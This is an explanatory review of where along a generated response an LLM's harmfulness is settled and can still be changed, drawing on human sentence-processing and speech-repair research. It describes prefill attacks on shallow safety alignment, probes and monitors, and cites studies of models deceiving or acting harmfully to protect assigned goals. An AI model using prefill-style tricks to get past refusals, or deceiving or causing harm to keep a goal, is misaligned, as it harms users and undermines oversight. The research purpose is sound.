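# Where along a generated response harmfulness is decided and can be overridden

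## What it means for the harmfulness of a response to be decided

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants want them to refuse some requests, such as one for working instructions for a weapon. A refusal declines the request and leaves out the information asked for. Models learn to refuse in safety training, which follows the main training on large amounts of text. Developers give the model sample replies to imitate, then let it write its own replies and reward those that human raters, or a second model standing in for them, prefer. Even after this training, the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and users have found many ways to make an answer more likely.

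A model generates a response token by token, so we can ask at which token its harmfulness is decided. Once we know how a response is generated, we can define "decided" in terms of probabilities, without assuming that anyone makes up their mind.

### How a chat model writes a response

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains that a template joins the messages, using control tokens to mark who is speaking and where each message ends. After the user's request, the template adds the assistant header, the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without a header, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it, though a few model families do not use one.

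From there the procedure is a loop. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the whole sequence so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer sequence. The loop ends when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, 2026). A model can write that it retracts an earlier statement, but the earlier tokens stay in the response and in the input to every later step.

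Write x for the request with its header, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the response. The probability of a whole response of T tokens is then a product, by the chain rule:

P(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁) × p(end | x, y₁ … y_T)

The last factor in a response's probability is the probability of stopping there, which *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) writes out explicitly. This factor matters for refusals because a response that apologises and stops shares all its other factors with one that begins with the same apology and then supplies the harmful answer.

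*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) represents generation as a tree. Each node is a partial response, and the branches below it are all the continuations the model could still write, with refusals in some and compliance in others. Each token the model samples eliminates the branches that don't begin with it.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the chain rule to construct an extreme case. Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two, which is 0, so the model never gives the answer in ordinary use, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest.

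Someone other than the model can supply the start of a response with a prefill, which is text that the model continues as its own. Prefills have innocent uses, such as making a reply begin as structured data. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that Claude models from the 4.6 generation on reject requests with a prefilled last turn, while earlier ones still accept them. People who run a model on their own machines can prefill whatever they like. Researchers can use a prefill to start at any chosen node of the tree of possible responses, though the model's own sampling might almost never reach that node. Reasoning models normally write out their working before they reply, but Hugging Face notes that prefilling the reply closes the reasoning before generation starts, so the model skips that stage.

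### The probability of a harmful outcome

Let H(t) be the probability that the finished response is harmful, given the request and the first t tokens, if the model continues sampling without intervention. H(0) is the probability just before the first token. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability that the finished response is safe, which is 1 − H(t).

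H(t) depends on the model, its sampling settings, and the judge of what counts as harmful. Asking where harmfulness is decided is only meaningful if sampling is random. If the software always takes the most probable token, the request fixes the entire response, so H(t) is 0 or 1 from the outset and harmfulness is trivially decided at position 0.

A response is committed when H(t) has come close to 1 or 0, say above 0.95 or below 0.05, though the exact thresholds are a convention. A turning point is a position where H(t) changes sharply and stays changed. The closest published definition comes from work on deception. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for sentences in a model's written reasoning that moved the probability of a deceptive outcome, estimated from repeated continuations, by more than 0.3. In one of their four models, only 16% of the deceptive reasoning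 traces contained an upward jump of that size. So a response can reach commitment in small steps, without a turning point.

H(t) is also a martingale, meaning that its current value is the average of its possible values one token later, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens. Einbinder and colleagues use this property of the safety probability in their proofs. H(t) therefore cannot drift predictably towards harm, because its current value would already include any foreseeable rise. Commitment is also unlikely to be reversed by further sampling. From H(t) = 0.97, the chance that continued sampling ever brings H down to 0.03 or lower is at most 0.03/0.97, or about 3%. If a model often recovers unaided from harmful openings, it was therefore not committed at those openings, however bad they looked.

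Most published experiments report the attack success rate, a coarser measure than H(t). It is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful response under a given attack. Qi and colleagues, for example, gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. When the attack is a prefill of k tokens, the attack success rate is the average of H(k) over the requests. A rate of 50% could mean that every request has a 50% chance of ending in a harmful response from that position, or that half the requests are certain to and half are certain not to. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated sampling from the same partial response.

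Another common measure is the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens w of P(w) × log( P(w) / Q(w) )

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions agree. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, and safety training has raised the probability of the refusing one from 0.3 to 0.9. With P as the trained model, the divergence is about 0.79 in natural logarithms. Researchers compute it at each position to find where in a response the trained model differs from the model before safety training. It measures how much the next-token distribution changes, so a large divergence can come from a change of wording that leaves H(t) the same.

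### Readable, settled, changeable

The claim that a model "decides early" can mean that harmfulness is readable in its internal state early, that the outcome is settled early, or that nobody can change the outcome after an early point. People often treat these as the same claim, but one can be true while another is false.

Readability concerns hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each token in each layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property off these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to studies in the 2010s that tested whether properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activity. Probes can often recover harmfulness very accurately. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a probe on the code model Codestral-Mamba-7B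 separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly at its best layer. But the model's behaviour did not depend on this information. The model rarely refuses anything, and amplifying its internal direction for refusal never produced a refusal. The output stayed the same or, at higher strengths, turned to nonsense.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured a gap of this kind in one model that answered "true" or "false" to factual statements under instructions to deceive. They broke its hidden states into component features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. These figures are for truthfulness and do not carry over to harmfulness, but features that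 help a probe detect harmfulness may likewise have little effect on the response.

No probe at position t, however good, can forecast the outcome better than H(t). The hidden states up to t depend only on the tokens so far, so they contain no information about the random draws that will select later tokens. If a probe at position 0 scores near 100% while the model's responses to the same request vary in harmfulness, the probe is detecting the harmfulness of the request rather than that of the response.

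The outcome is settled once the model has committed to it, and the text so far is a poor guide to whether it has. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) treats a related case, yes-or-no questions, and defines the lead as how long before the answer appears in the text the model's preference between "yes" and "no" stabilises on that answer. A harmful response could also have a lead, with H(t) close to 1 while the text is still a bland introduction.

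H(t) describes what happens when nobody intervenes in the model's generation. How late the outcome can still be changed depends on the intervention. An operator might insert a sentence, alter the hidden states or forbid certain tokens, and each of these replaces the model's usual sampling with another procedure that has its own probability of harm. Einbinder and colleagues use separate notation for the original model's safety probability and the altered model's. Their intervention allows only tokens after which the original model's chance of finishing safely stays above a threshold, so it stops working at the position where no such token remains. A monitor that discards the whole response works up to the last token, provided nobody has read the text yet.

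### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up figures throughout, that a model receives a harmful request. With probability 0.90 its first token begins a refusal, after which the chance of a harmful outcome is 0.01. With probability 0.10 the first token begins a compliant answer, after which the chance is 0.60. H(0) is the weighted average, 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.069. Now suppose the first token begins a compliant answer and the response develops as follows. The last column gives the probability of harm if an operator inserts a sentence declining the request at that position and then lets the model continue.

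| Tokens written | Text so far | H(t), model left alone | With an inserted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 | start of a compliant opening | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 12 | first sentence complete | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 40 | general background, nothing usable | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 60 | first usable details | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 80 | most of the harmful content | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose also that a probe recognises the request as harmful 99% of the time at position 0. Harmfulness is then readable at position 0, the outcome is settled by position 12, and the inserted sentence still works well at position 40 but poorly at 60, by which time the harmful content has been written. The turning point comes at the first token, where H(t) jumps by more than 0.5, well before commitment. If someone ran the same request a thousand times, about 69 responses would end in harm, and the probe's reading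 at position 0 would be the same each time.

### Two rival pictures

On one view, the decision is made in the first few tokens or even before them, and the rest of the response carries it out. The extreme case from Qi and colleagues fits this view exactly. They argue that real models come close, because safety training mainly changes the first few output tokens, a condition they call shallow alignment. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) gives an example from a different setting. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that it could keep only by doing something harmful. The model's choice between harm and refusal, measured from the probabilities of a single answer token, almost perfectly predicted the tool call (a written command to other software) that it then generated.

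On the other view, the outcome stays open throughout the response, and any token might change it. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers from each token onward and found that the likely answer could change after a single token, sometimes just a punctuation mark. On one trivia question, the correct answer was the most common until the 34th token, when a wrong one almost completely replaced it. They suggest that changes at such unlikely places might mean the model has not planned a final answer and in effect decides it while sampling. They did not test harmful requests, and a model with safety training might behave quite differently on those.

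The martingale rule makes the disagreement measurable. The expected sum of the squared changes in H(t), from the first token to the last, is always H(0) × (1 − H(0)), whatever the model does in between. This fixes the total amount of uncertainty, and the two pictures differ in where in the response that uncertainty is resolved. In the invented example, the total is 0.064 and the first token accounts for 0.031, about half. Under the early picture, nearly all of the total comes from the opening tokens, while under the open picture a substantial share comes from the middle and the end.

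That comparison only concerns when the outcome is settled. A model that settles early is not necessarily hard to redirect late. Without intervention, its outcome could be settled by the fifth token, yet a slight intervention at the two-hundredth could still change it. Separate experiments are therefore needed to determine how late a response can be changed.

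## How people commit to an interpretation and revise it

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how soon readers and listeners settle on what a sentence means, and how hard it is for them to change their minds. A smaller body of research covers how speakers notice and correct their own mistakes mid-sentence. Speaking is closer to what a model does when it writes a response, but most of the ideas about commitment come from research on reading.

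### Reading one word at a time

*Uniform Representations for Syntax-Semantics Arbitration* (Mahesh and Eiselt, 1994) summarises the evidence, including work by Marslen-Wilson and Tyler, that readers and listeners work out grammar, meaning and reference as the words come in. Working memory is small and speech arrives in real time, so people can't keep track of every possible analysis. They commit to an interpretation early, and the next words sometimes show that it was wrong.

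The beginning of a garden-path sentence suggests a structure that its end rules out. Thomas Bever's famous example from 1970 is "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse somebody raced past the barn fell. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) uses a sentence that is easier to follow step by step: "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods."

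"While" opens a subordinate clause, so a main clause has to follow. "The man" is the subject of the subordinate clause and "hunted" is its verb. "Hunted" can be used with or without an object, so "the deer" could be its object or the subject of the main clause. Readers generally take it as the object. The next word, "ran", needs a subject, but the reader has already given every noun another role. The reader has to make "the deer" the subject of "ran" and reread "hunted" as a verb without an object. Psychologists call this reanalysis, which means giving up a first interpretation and building another. A reader who completes it understands that the man is hunting something unspecified.

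Serial and parallel accounts explain the initial mistake differently. In Frazier and Rayner's serial account, readers build a single structure and attach each new word to the clause they are already in, if the grammar permits. In parallel accounts, readers keep several structures active and rank each by how well everything they know supports it. "Hunt" usually has an object and the sentence has no comma, so the object reading ranks highest. The accounts differ more at "ran", where a serial reader has to build a new structure and a parallel reader can promote one that is already active.

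Some evidence suggests that people sometimes keep more than one interpretation open and sometimes commit to one. According to Mahesh and Eiselt, experiments by Stowe showed that readers delay a decision when grammar and meaning favour different structures, but choose by grammar alone once they run out of memory. A language model assigns probabilities to every possible continuation, but the text it generates contains only one.

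Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, is the parallel account in its most mathematical form. It ties the difficulty of a word to how improbable the word was:

surprisal of w = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that after "the deer" a reader gives the object reading a probability of 0.95 and the subject reading 0.05. Suppose "ran" would come next with probability 0.02 on the subject reading and never on the object reading. Then P(ran) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, a surprisal of about 10 bits. A comma after "hunted" would make the subject reading certain, raising P(ran) to 0.02 and lowering the surprisal to about 5.6 bits. The difference of 4.3 bits arises because, without the comma, the reader favoured the wrong reading.

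Lengthening the sentence so that the man hunted "the deer that was brown and graceful" leaves the probabilities at 0.95 and 0.05 if the added words are equally likely on both readings. The surprisal of the less likely reading therefore stays at 4.3 bits. On this theory, readers don't become more committed just because time passes, and H(t), the probability of a harmful outcome, doesn't change for that reason alone either.

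### Whether a longer commitment is harder to undo

Other theories hold that people become more committed to an interpretation over time. The best evidence for this began with Ferreira and Henderson (1991), who asked people to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Participants accepted "After the Martians invaded the town was evacuated" 69% of the time. Adding "that the city bordered" after "the town" lowered acceptance to 18%. Longer sentences are harder in general, but the same addition to a sentence without a garden path lowered acceptance only from 82% to 64%.

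The position of the extra words mattered more than their number. Readers could still reanalyze the sentence easily when adjectives came before the noun, as in "the small and friendly town", but had difficulty when phrases came after it. Ferreira and Henderson reasoned that readers give a phrase its role in the sentence when they reach its main noun, so an early noun leaves them with the wrong interpretation for longer. A later study by Sturt and colleagues, which used a different reading task, did not find this effect of position.

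Tabor and Hutchins (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Sentence Processing*, named the phenomenon "digging-in" and built a computer model that produces it. In the model, the bond between "hunted" and "the deer" grows in proportion to its current strength, so a wrong bond that has had time to grow takes longer to undo. They repeated the grammaticality result with 20 students, using sentences such as "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon grew". Another 48 students then read the sentences word by word, pressing a key for each new word. Lengthening the ambiguous stretch slowed them on the last word more in garden-path sentences than in controls. Short garden-path sentences caused no measurable slowdown, though the model predicted a small one. In a third experiment, readers who had made two wrong attachments had more trouble than readers who had made one, so the amount of wrong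 structure may matter as well as its age.

There is less evidence that time alone makes a misreading harder to revise. Tabor and Hutchins describe an experiment in which Bailey and Ferreira played people a garden-path sentence with an "uh uh" in it. Listeners accepted the sentence 93% of the time when the hesitation came before the misread noun and 78% when it came after, which could mean that they became more committed to the wrong reading during the pause. Barking dogs and slamming doors in the same places had a similar effect. But listeners may also take a pause as a sign that a new clause is starting, which would explain the result even if time alone had no effect.

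Eye-tracking studies have disagreed too. In 1982, Frazier and Rayner found that people read more slowly and looked back more often after long ambiguous stretches, with no such difference in control sentences. Later critics faulted the design of their materials. In 1993, Ferreira and Henderson instead found longer reading times on the disambiguating word after short stretches.

The most direct challenge comes from Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026). In *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, they noticed that Tabor and Hutchins had always put the disambiguating word at the very end of the sentence, so they varied whether the sentence continued after it. In their first experiment, 167 people had to choose at each step which of two words continued the sentence, a task that makes it hard to move on without understanding. The garden path slowed them by about 450 milliseconds at the disambiguating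 word. Lengthening the ambiguous stretch did not reliably add to the delay, and when the sentence continued beyond that word, the trend was slightly toward a shorter delay. Their second experiment, in which 225 people pressed a key for each word, had the same pattern. Digging-in trends appeared only at the ends of sentences, and even there they were not statistically significant.

These experiments cover one construction, and the data are too noisy to prove that longer stretches help. The results do make it doubtful that commitment grows steadily stronger as people read. The same data also pose a problem for surprisal theory. People in the first experiment took about 470 milliseconds longer on the disambiguating words of garden-path sentences than Maina-Kilaas and Levy predicted from language models' surprisal estimates. In mid-sentence, this gap was about the same for long and short stretches.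 Reanalysis seems to take extra time that next-word probabilities don't account for, but this extra time does not appear to grow with the length of the stretch.

Readers slow down at the end of any sentence, which psychologists call wrap-up. In the second experiment, even disambiguating words in sentences without a garden path took about 230 milliseconds longer than predicted when they ended the sentence, compared with 17 milliseconds when they came in the middle. Nobody is sure what readers do with this time. Tabor and Hutchins considered whether readers might be taking stock or resting, but thought neither idea explained their result well. Maina-Kilaas and Levy suggest that reading times at the end of a sentence partly reflect difficulty that comes after the sentence is over. That would fit the older findings, since the most consistent evidence for digging-in comes from judgements people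 make after they finish reading.

### First readings that linger

Reanalysis can also succeed only partly. Christianson and colleagues had students read sentences about Bill, who hunted while a deer ran into the woods, and then asked, "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The correct answer was "no", because the sentence doesn't say that he did. One group of 36 students saw the words flash up one at a time, and another 36 read whole sentences at their own pace. In some versions the deer paced in a zoo, which made it implausible that Bill was hunting it. In the control sentences Bill hunted a pheasant while the deer ran, so there was no garden path. The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrongly "yes".

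| Sentence | Single words, short | Single words, long | Whole sentence, short | Whole sentence, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path, deer in the woods | 44.0 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 43.7 |
| Garden path, deer in the zoo | 20.2 | 43.7 | 11.1 | 31.4 |
| Control with pheasant | 21.4 | 31.0 | 10.7 | 16.3 |

Students who gave the wrong answer after a plausible garden path were about as confident as those who gave the right one, so they were probably not guessing. The single-word experiment showed no sign of digging-in, since the longer version raised wrong answers by 7 points for plausible garden paths and by nearly 10 for controls. In the other comparisons, length had a larger effect in garden-path sentences than in controls.

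Some of these answers must come from ordinary inference. If a man is hunting and a deer is nearby, it is reasonable to guess that he is hunting the deer, and naming a pheasant in the control makes that guess less tempting. Christianson and colleagues therefore ran further experiments, including one with the clauses reversed ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), which allows the same inference without a garden path. From five experiments, they concluded that people often understand that the deer ran into the woods but still think the man was hunting it.

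That leaves open whether readers fail to build the right structure or build it but keep the old one. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, used two eye-tracking experiments to separate these possibilities. They attributed the lingering misinterpretations to competition between structures, which would mean that building the correct one does not erase the wrong one.

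### How speakers catch their own mistakes

Speakers have usually said part of the wrong thing before they correct it, whereas readers can revise an interpretation silently. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, asked 53 Dutch speakers to describe patterns of coloured dots, and collected 959 corrections from their 2,809 descriptions. In a typical one, translated here, the speaker says "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue". The speaker continues for three syllables after the wrong word, "left", then stops, hesitates, goes back to "from" and says "pink" instead.

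In Levelt's account, a speaker forms a message, finds words and sounds for it, and pronounces them. He argued that speakers have little or no access to the middle step, so they check their speech by listening to it, either aloud or in their heads. They use the same system they use to understand other people, and compare what they hear with what they meant. Researchers later called this the perceptual loop theory.

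Levelt proposed that speakers stop as soon as they notice trouble, whatever the grammar of the sentence. He called this the Main Interruption Rule. Speakers who had talked on past the wrong word stopped at the end of a phrase 66% of the time, against 58% at comparable points in their other utterances. Levelt concluded that people are better at noticing trouble towards the end of a phrase, not that they notice it earlier and finish the phrase before stopping. If they were finishing the phrase, speakers who stopped right after the wrong word should have stopped at phrase ends less often, but they did so 74% of the time.

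He checked this on colour names, where he could count the errors that nobody corrected. Speakers fixed 218 of 472 wrong colour names (46%). They caught about 15% of the errors in mid-phrase and 57% of those at the end of a phrase. As an exception to the rule, speakers tend to finish a word that is correct in itself. They broke off in the middle of 23% of plainly wrong words but only 7% of words that were merely imprecise, perhaps because listeners take a broken-off word to be wrong.

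Repairs also depend on the grammar of the words they replace. Levelt found that a repair is well formed when it stands in the same grammatical relation to the abandoned words as one half of an "and" or "or" phrase does to the other. Of the 959 repairs, about 42% fixed errors, 30% improved wording that was accurate but unsuitable, and 25% were covert repairs, where a speaker hesitated or repeated a word without changing anything. Speakers dropped the current message for a different one in only 10 repairs.

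Later work has kept the idea of inner monitoring but questioned much of the rest of Levelt's theory. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) reviews the evidence. In one study, the times from error to interruption had an early peak at about 140 milliseconds. Hearing an error and reacting to it should take 350 to 400 milliseconds, so speakers must have noticed those errors before they heard them. A second peak came about 500 milliseconds later, which Levelt's theory would explain by speakers hearing their errors aloud. But when experimenters drowned out the speakers' voices with noise, the speakers caught just as many errors late.

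Evidence from patients with brain damage is a more serious problem for the theory that people monitor their own speech with their comprehension system. If they did, comprehension and self-monitoring should fail together, and often they don't. Some patients understand speech well and catch other people's errors but miss their own. One woman with intact hearing had almost entirely lost the ability to understand speech, yet she corrected many of her mistakes in speech sounds while ignoring her mistakes in meaning. Healthy people also detect more errors in other people's speech than in their own. A rival theory, conflict monitoring, doesn't rely on comprehension. It proposes that two speech plans are active at once and that the brain registers the competition between them.

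Research has also challenged the Main Interruption Rule. *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* measured 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many callers resumed faster than any existing model allowed, which suggests that people plan a correction while they are still talking. According to *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking* (2008), stopping at once is best for accuracy, while talking on until the repair is ready is best for fluency. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite evidence that speakers sometimes do wait for the repair, which means they can briefly continue an utterance after noticing a problem in it.

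### Slips that people stop before speaking

The experiments most similar to refusal involve words that people would be embarrassed to say. Motley, Camden and Baars tried to provoke people into swapping the first sounds of two words. Participants silently read several word pairs whose first sounds followed the same pattern, then had to say aloud a pair with the pattern reversed. "Tool carts" can slip into a harmless phrase and "tool kits" into a vulgar one. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that participants made fewer of the vulgar slips. Their skin also showed signs of arousal when they correctly said pairs that could have become vulgar, so they had probably formed the slip internally and stopped it.

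In *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms Is Associated With Altered Medial Frontal Negativity*, Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020) ran a version of this with 32 German speakers while recording their brain activity. Each person received 152 pairs that could turn into a taboo word and 152 that could turn into a neutral one. They slipped on 0.43% of the taboo pairs and 0.91% of the neutral pairs. The difference is statistically significant but rests on about 21 slips against 44 in total. A brain signal associated with conflict was stronger for taboo pairs 600 to 800 milliseconds after they appeared, though the difference was reliable on its own at only one of the six electrodes analysed. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which people made more taboo slips than neutral ones.

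The reason for the effect is also in dispute. In a related task, people name pictures more slowly when a taboo word appears alongside. *The neurobiology of taboo language processing* describes two explanations. Speakers may detect the taboo word in their inner speech and scrutinise whatever they say next, or the word may just grab their attention. Attention alone is a weaker explanation for the slip experiments, because the taboo word never appears on the screen. These experiments are reasonable evidence that people can detect and block an unwanted word before saying it, but the numbers are small.

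### Five predictions for harmful responses

If language models resemble people in these respects, experiments on harmful responses should turn out in the following ways.

1. Commitment comes early. Readers settle on an interpretation well before the sentence rules out the others. Most of the movement in H(t) should likewise fall in the first few tokens, before any harmful detail appears. Large changes in the middle of responses would count against this.

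2. Recovery gets harder with length. A model should return to a refusal less often after a long harmful partial response than after a short one. The human evidence for this is mixed, and the two theories behind it differ on harmless padding. If commitment hardens by itself, bland filler after a compliant opening should make recovery rarer. If only information counts, filler should matter only so far as it makes a harmful continuation more likely.

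3. Boundaries help recovery. Speakers catch more errors at the ends of phrases, and readers do extra work at the ends of sentences. A model's returns to safety should cluster just after such points.

4. The abandoned course leaves traces. A response that turns back should differ from one that refused from the start. It might still supply some of the harmful detail after declining, or slide back into compliance more easily. One test is to insert the same refusing sentence at position 0 and at position 40, and compare the chance of harm afterwards.

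5. Detecting a problem is separate from producing text. Some patients understand speech well and still miss their own errors, and healthy speakers can talk on after noticing one. A model's hidden states might therefore register harm while it continues to write harmful text. A separate monitor might also catch what the writing model lets pass.

The first and last of these have the strongest evidence in humans. The second has the weakest, at least for what happens before a sentence ends.

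### Where the comparison may fail

People can plan a word and reject it before saying it, as the slip experiments showed and Levelt's covert repairs suggest. A model that replies without a reasoning stage has no comparable draft. Reasoning models come closer to inner speech because they can write out a plan and reject it before they reply.

Readers also have no control over how a sentence continues, so even a reader who is sure that the man hunted the deer has to revise that interpretation at "ran". A model that has begun to comply with a harmful request generates its own next words, which will tend to fit what it has already written, so it may never produce a word that forces a revision. Grammar doesn't require a change of course either, because a harmful answer can be grammatical to the end. For both reasons, a model could be harder to redirect than a reader.

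Neither a plain model nor a speaker can delete a word already produced. When a speaker describing coloured dots says "left, uh, pink", the listener discards "left" and loses nothing. But someone who wanted harmful information can keep it after the model apologises. Late recovery therefore helps less in a harmful response than in a description of dots, and an experiment has to judge the whole response rather than its last sentence.

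Most human repairs are also smaller than the change a refusal requires. A speaker who replaces one colour name with another still wants to describe the same pattern, but a model that stops partway through a harmful answer has to abandon the answer. That is closer to the 10 repairs in which Levelt's speakers dropped their message. His detection rates come from wrong colour names and may be a poor guide to changes that large.

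Finally, people can slow down. Participants in one of Maina-Kilaas and Levy's experiments spent nearly half a second longer on a difficult word, and people also take longer at the ends of sentences. A standard language model passes every token through the same number of layers. If boundaries help people because they pause there to think, a model may get no such benefit unless it learned in training to change course at those points.

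## How language models handle sentences that mislead them

Garden-path sentences mislead language models as well as people, and researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal states while it processes one. They can therefore test the comparison between models and people on harmless text before applying it to harmful responses.

Unlike readers, models that write from left to right compute the hidden states for each token when it arrives and never revise them. When "ran" arrives in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the states for "the deer" are already fixed, so any correction has to go into the states of "ran" and later tokens. Some other models, such as RoBERTa, do recompute the states for earlier words. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) gave RoBERTa sentences one word at a time and saw the vectors for earlier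 words shift near the point where the sentence becomes clear and then recover.

### Both readings at once

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the internal features that determine how a model continues an ambiguous opening. They worked mainly with Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, and repeated the work on the larger Gemma-2-2b. One opening was "After the politician signed the bill". A comma fits if the politician signed the bill, and "was" fits if "the bill" starts a new clause. Pythia gave the comma more probability. For the opening "The guitarist knew the song", it gave "was" more probability than a full stop, so that opening did not mislead it.

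The researchers found the features using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few components that people can often interpret. In sentences like the one about the politician, 65 features had a sizeable effect on the choice between the comma and "was". Most were in the early layers and detected particular words. Some in later layers were active on subjects, objects, or words that could end a clause.

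Hanna and Mueller then altered these features. At "bill" they turned the subject detectors up and the object detectors off, and they moved the end-of-clause signal back to "signed", which made the model favour "was". Similar changes in the other direction reversed its preference in sentences like the one about the guitarist, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The interventions also worked on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each type.

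Without intervention, features for both readings were active in the model on the same ambiguous sentence. Probes trained to read grammatical relations from the hidden states also assigned some probability to each reading. The model favours one reading but keeps the other available, as parallel accounts of sentence processing propose that people do.

Hanna and Mueller also asked yes-or-no questions about complete garden-path sentences. Pythia tended to give the same answer to everything, but Gemma was right 71% of the time on the politician type and 83% on the guitarist type. The features behind the answers had almost no overlap with those behind the first reading, and many just promoted "Yes" or "No". Hanna and Mueller therefore found no sign that Gemma had repaired its first reading, which should have reused the earlier features. They also found none of the new grammatical features that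 should have appeared if Gemma had reanalysed the sentence as people are thought to do.

However, the selected features capture the models' behaviour poorly. On a measure where 1 means they reproduce the full model's preference, Pythia's two sets scored 0.20 and 3.48, and Gemma's scored 0.07 and 0.23. Gemma may have a repair mechanism that this method missed.

### Less surprised than people

Surprisal underestimates how much garden-path sentences slow people down, as it did in Maina-Kilaas and Levy's experiments. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) compares the predicted and measured delays for sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset", which means that the girl who was fed the lamb was upset. People take over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than they do in an unambiguous version. For GPT-2, an early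 OpenAI model, surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. Each bit adds roughly 2 milliseconds to reading time in ordinary text, so surprisal predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds.

People might slow down more than models predict because they keep fewer readings in mind. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit sentence structures, limiting each model to between 1 and 1,000 structures at a time. Limits between two and ten generally produced the largest predicted delays. But even when the researchers removed every structure that fitted the correct reading, the predicted delays were far shorter than people's. The researchers suggest that people also reanalyze the sentence.

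Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on human reading times for garden-path sentences. The model then produced surprisals large enough to match people's delays on sentences it had not seen. Next-word probabilities can therefore account for the whole delay in principle, but we don't yet know whether people's expectations resemble those of the fine-tuned model. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, got a better fit than surprisal by measuring how much each word changed a model's probabilities for different sentence structures, regardless of how predictable the word itself was.

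The mismatch appears in every layer of a model, not just its final output. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, calculated surprisal from every layer of 19 models. In previous work, early layers had best predicted ordinary reading times, but here they barely distinguished ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. This may be because they respond mostly to neighbouring words, and "the lamb remained" is a normal sequence on its own. Later layers came closer to the human delays, but every layer underestimated them. Kuribayashi and colleagues note that models apply essentially the same operations to all inputs, whereas many psychologists regard reanalysis as a special operation triggered by difficulty.

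Models also show no sign of digging-in at the disambiguating word. When Maina-Kilaas and Levy ran 16 models on the sentences from their reading experiments, a longer ambiguous stretch made the disambiguating word slightly less surprising, whether or not that word ended the sentence. *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (2026) shows mathematically that a reader who keeps a few interpretations and repeatedly resamples them should dig in, because each resampling can drop the correct one. An ordinary language model computes next-word probabilities without such resampling.

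### The same questions for people and models

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, compared comprehension in people and language models. They showed people sentences one word at a time and asked one question about each, with ten people for each of 456 combinations of sentence and question. Participants answered 95.4% of simple questions correctly, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of questions about the misreading, such as whether the man hunted the deer. The 37.0% figure includes reordered sentences like the ones Christianson and colleagues used, which have no garden path.

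The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, averaged 78%, although it received each sentence whole. Like people, many models made more errors when the sentence was a garden path, when the noun was a plausible object, and when the verb was one like "hunt" rather than one like "wash", which can mean washing oneself. Within each family of models, the order of difficulty across sentences was closer to people's for larger models. These similar errors don't show that models and people process sentences in similar ways, since Gemma's answers in Hanna and Mueller's experiment seemed to depend little on grammar.

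### What an abandoned reading leaves behind

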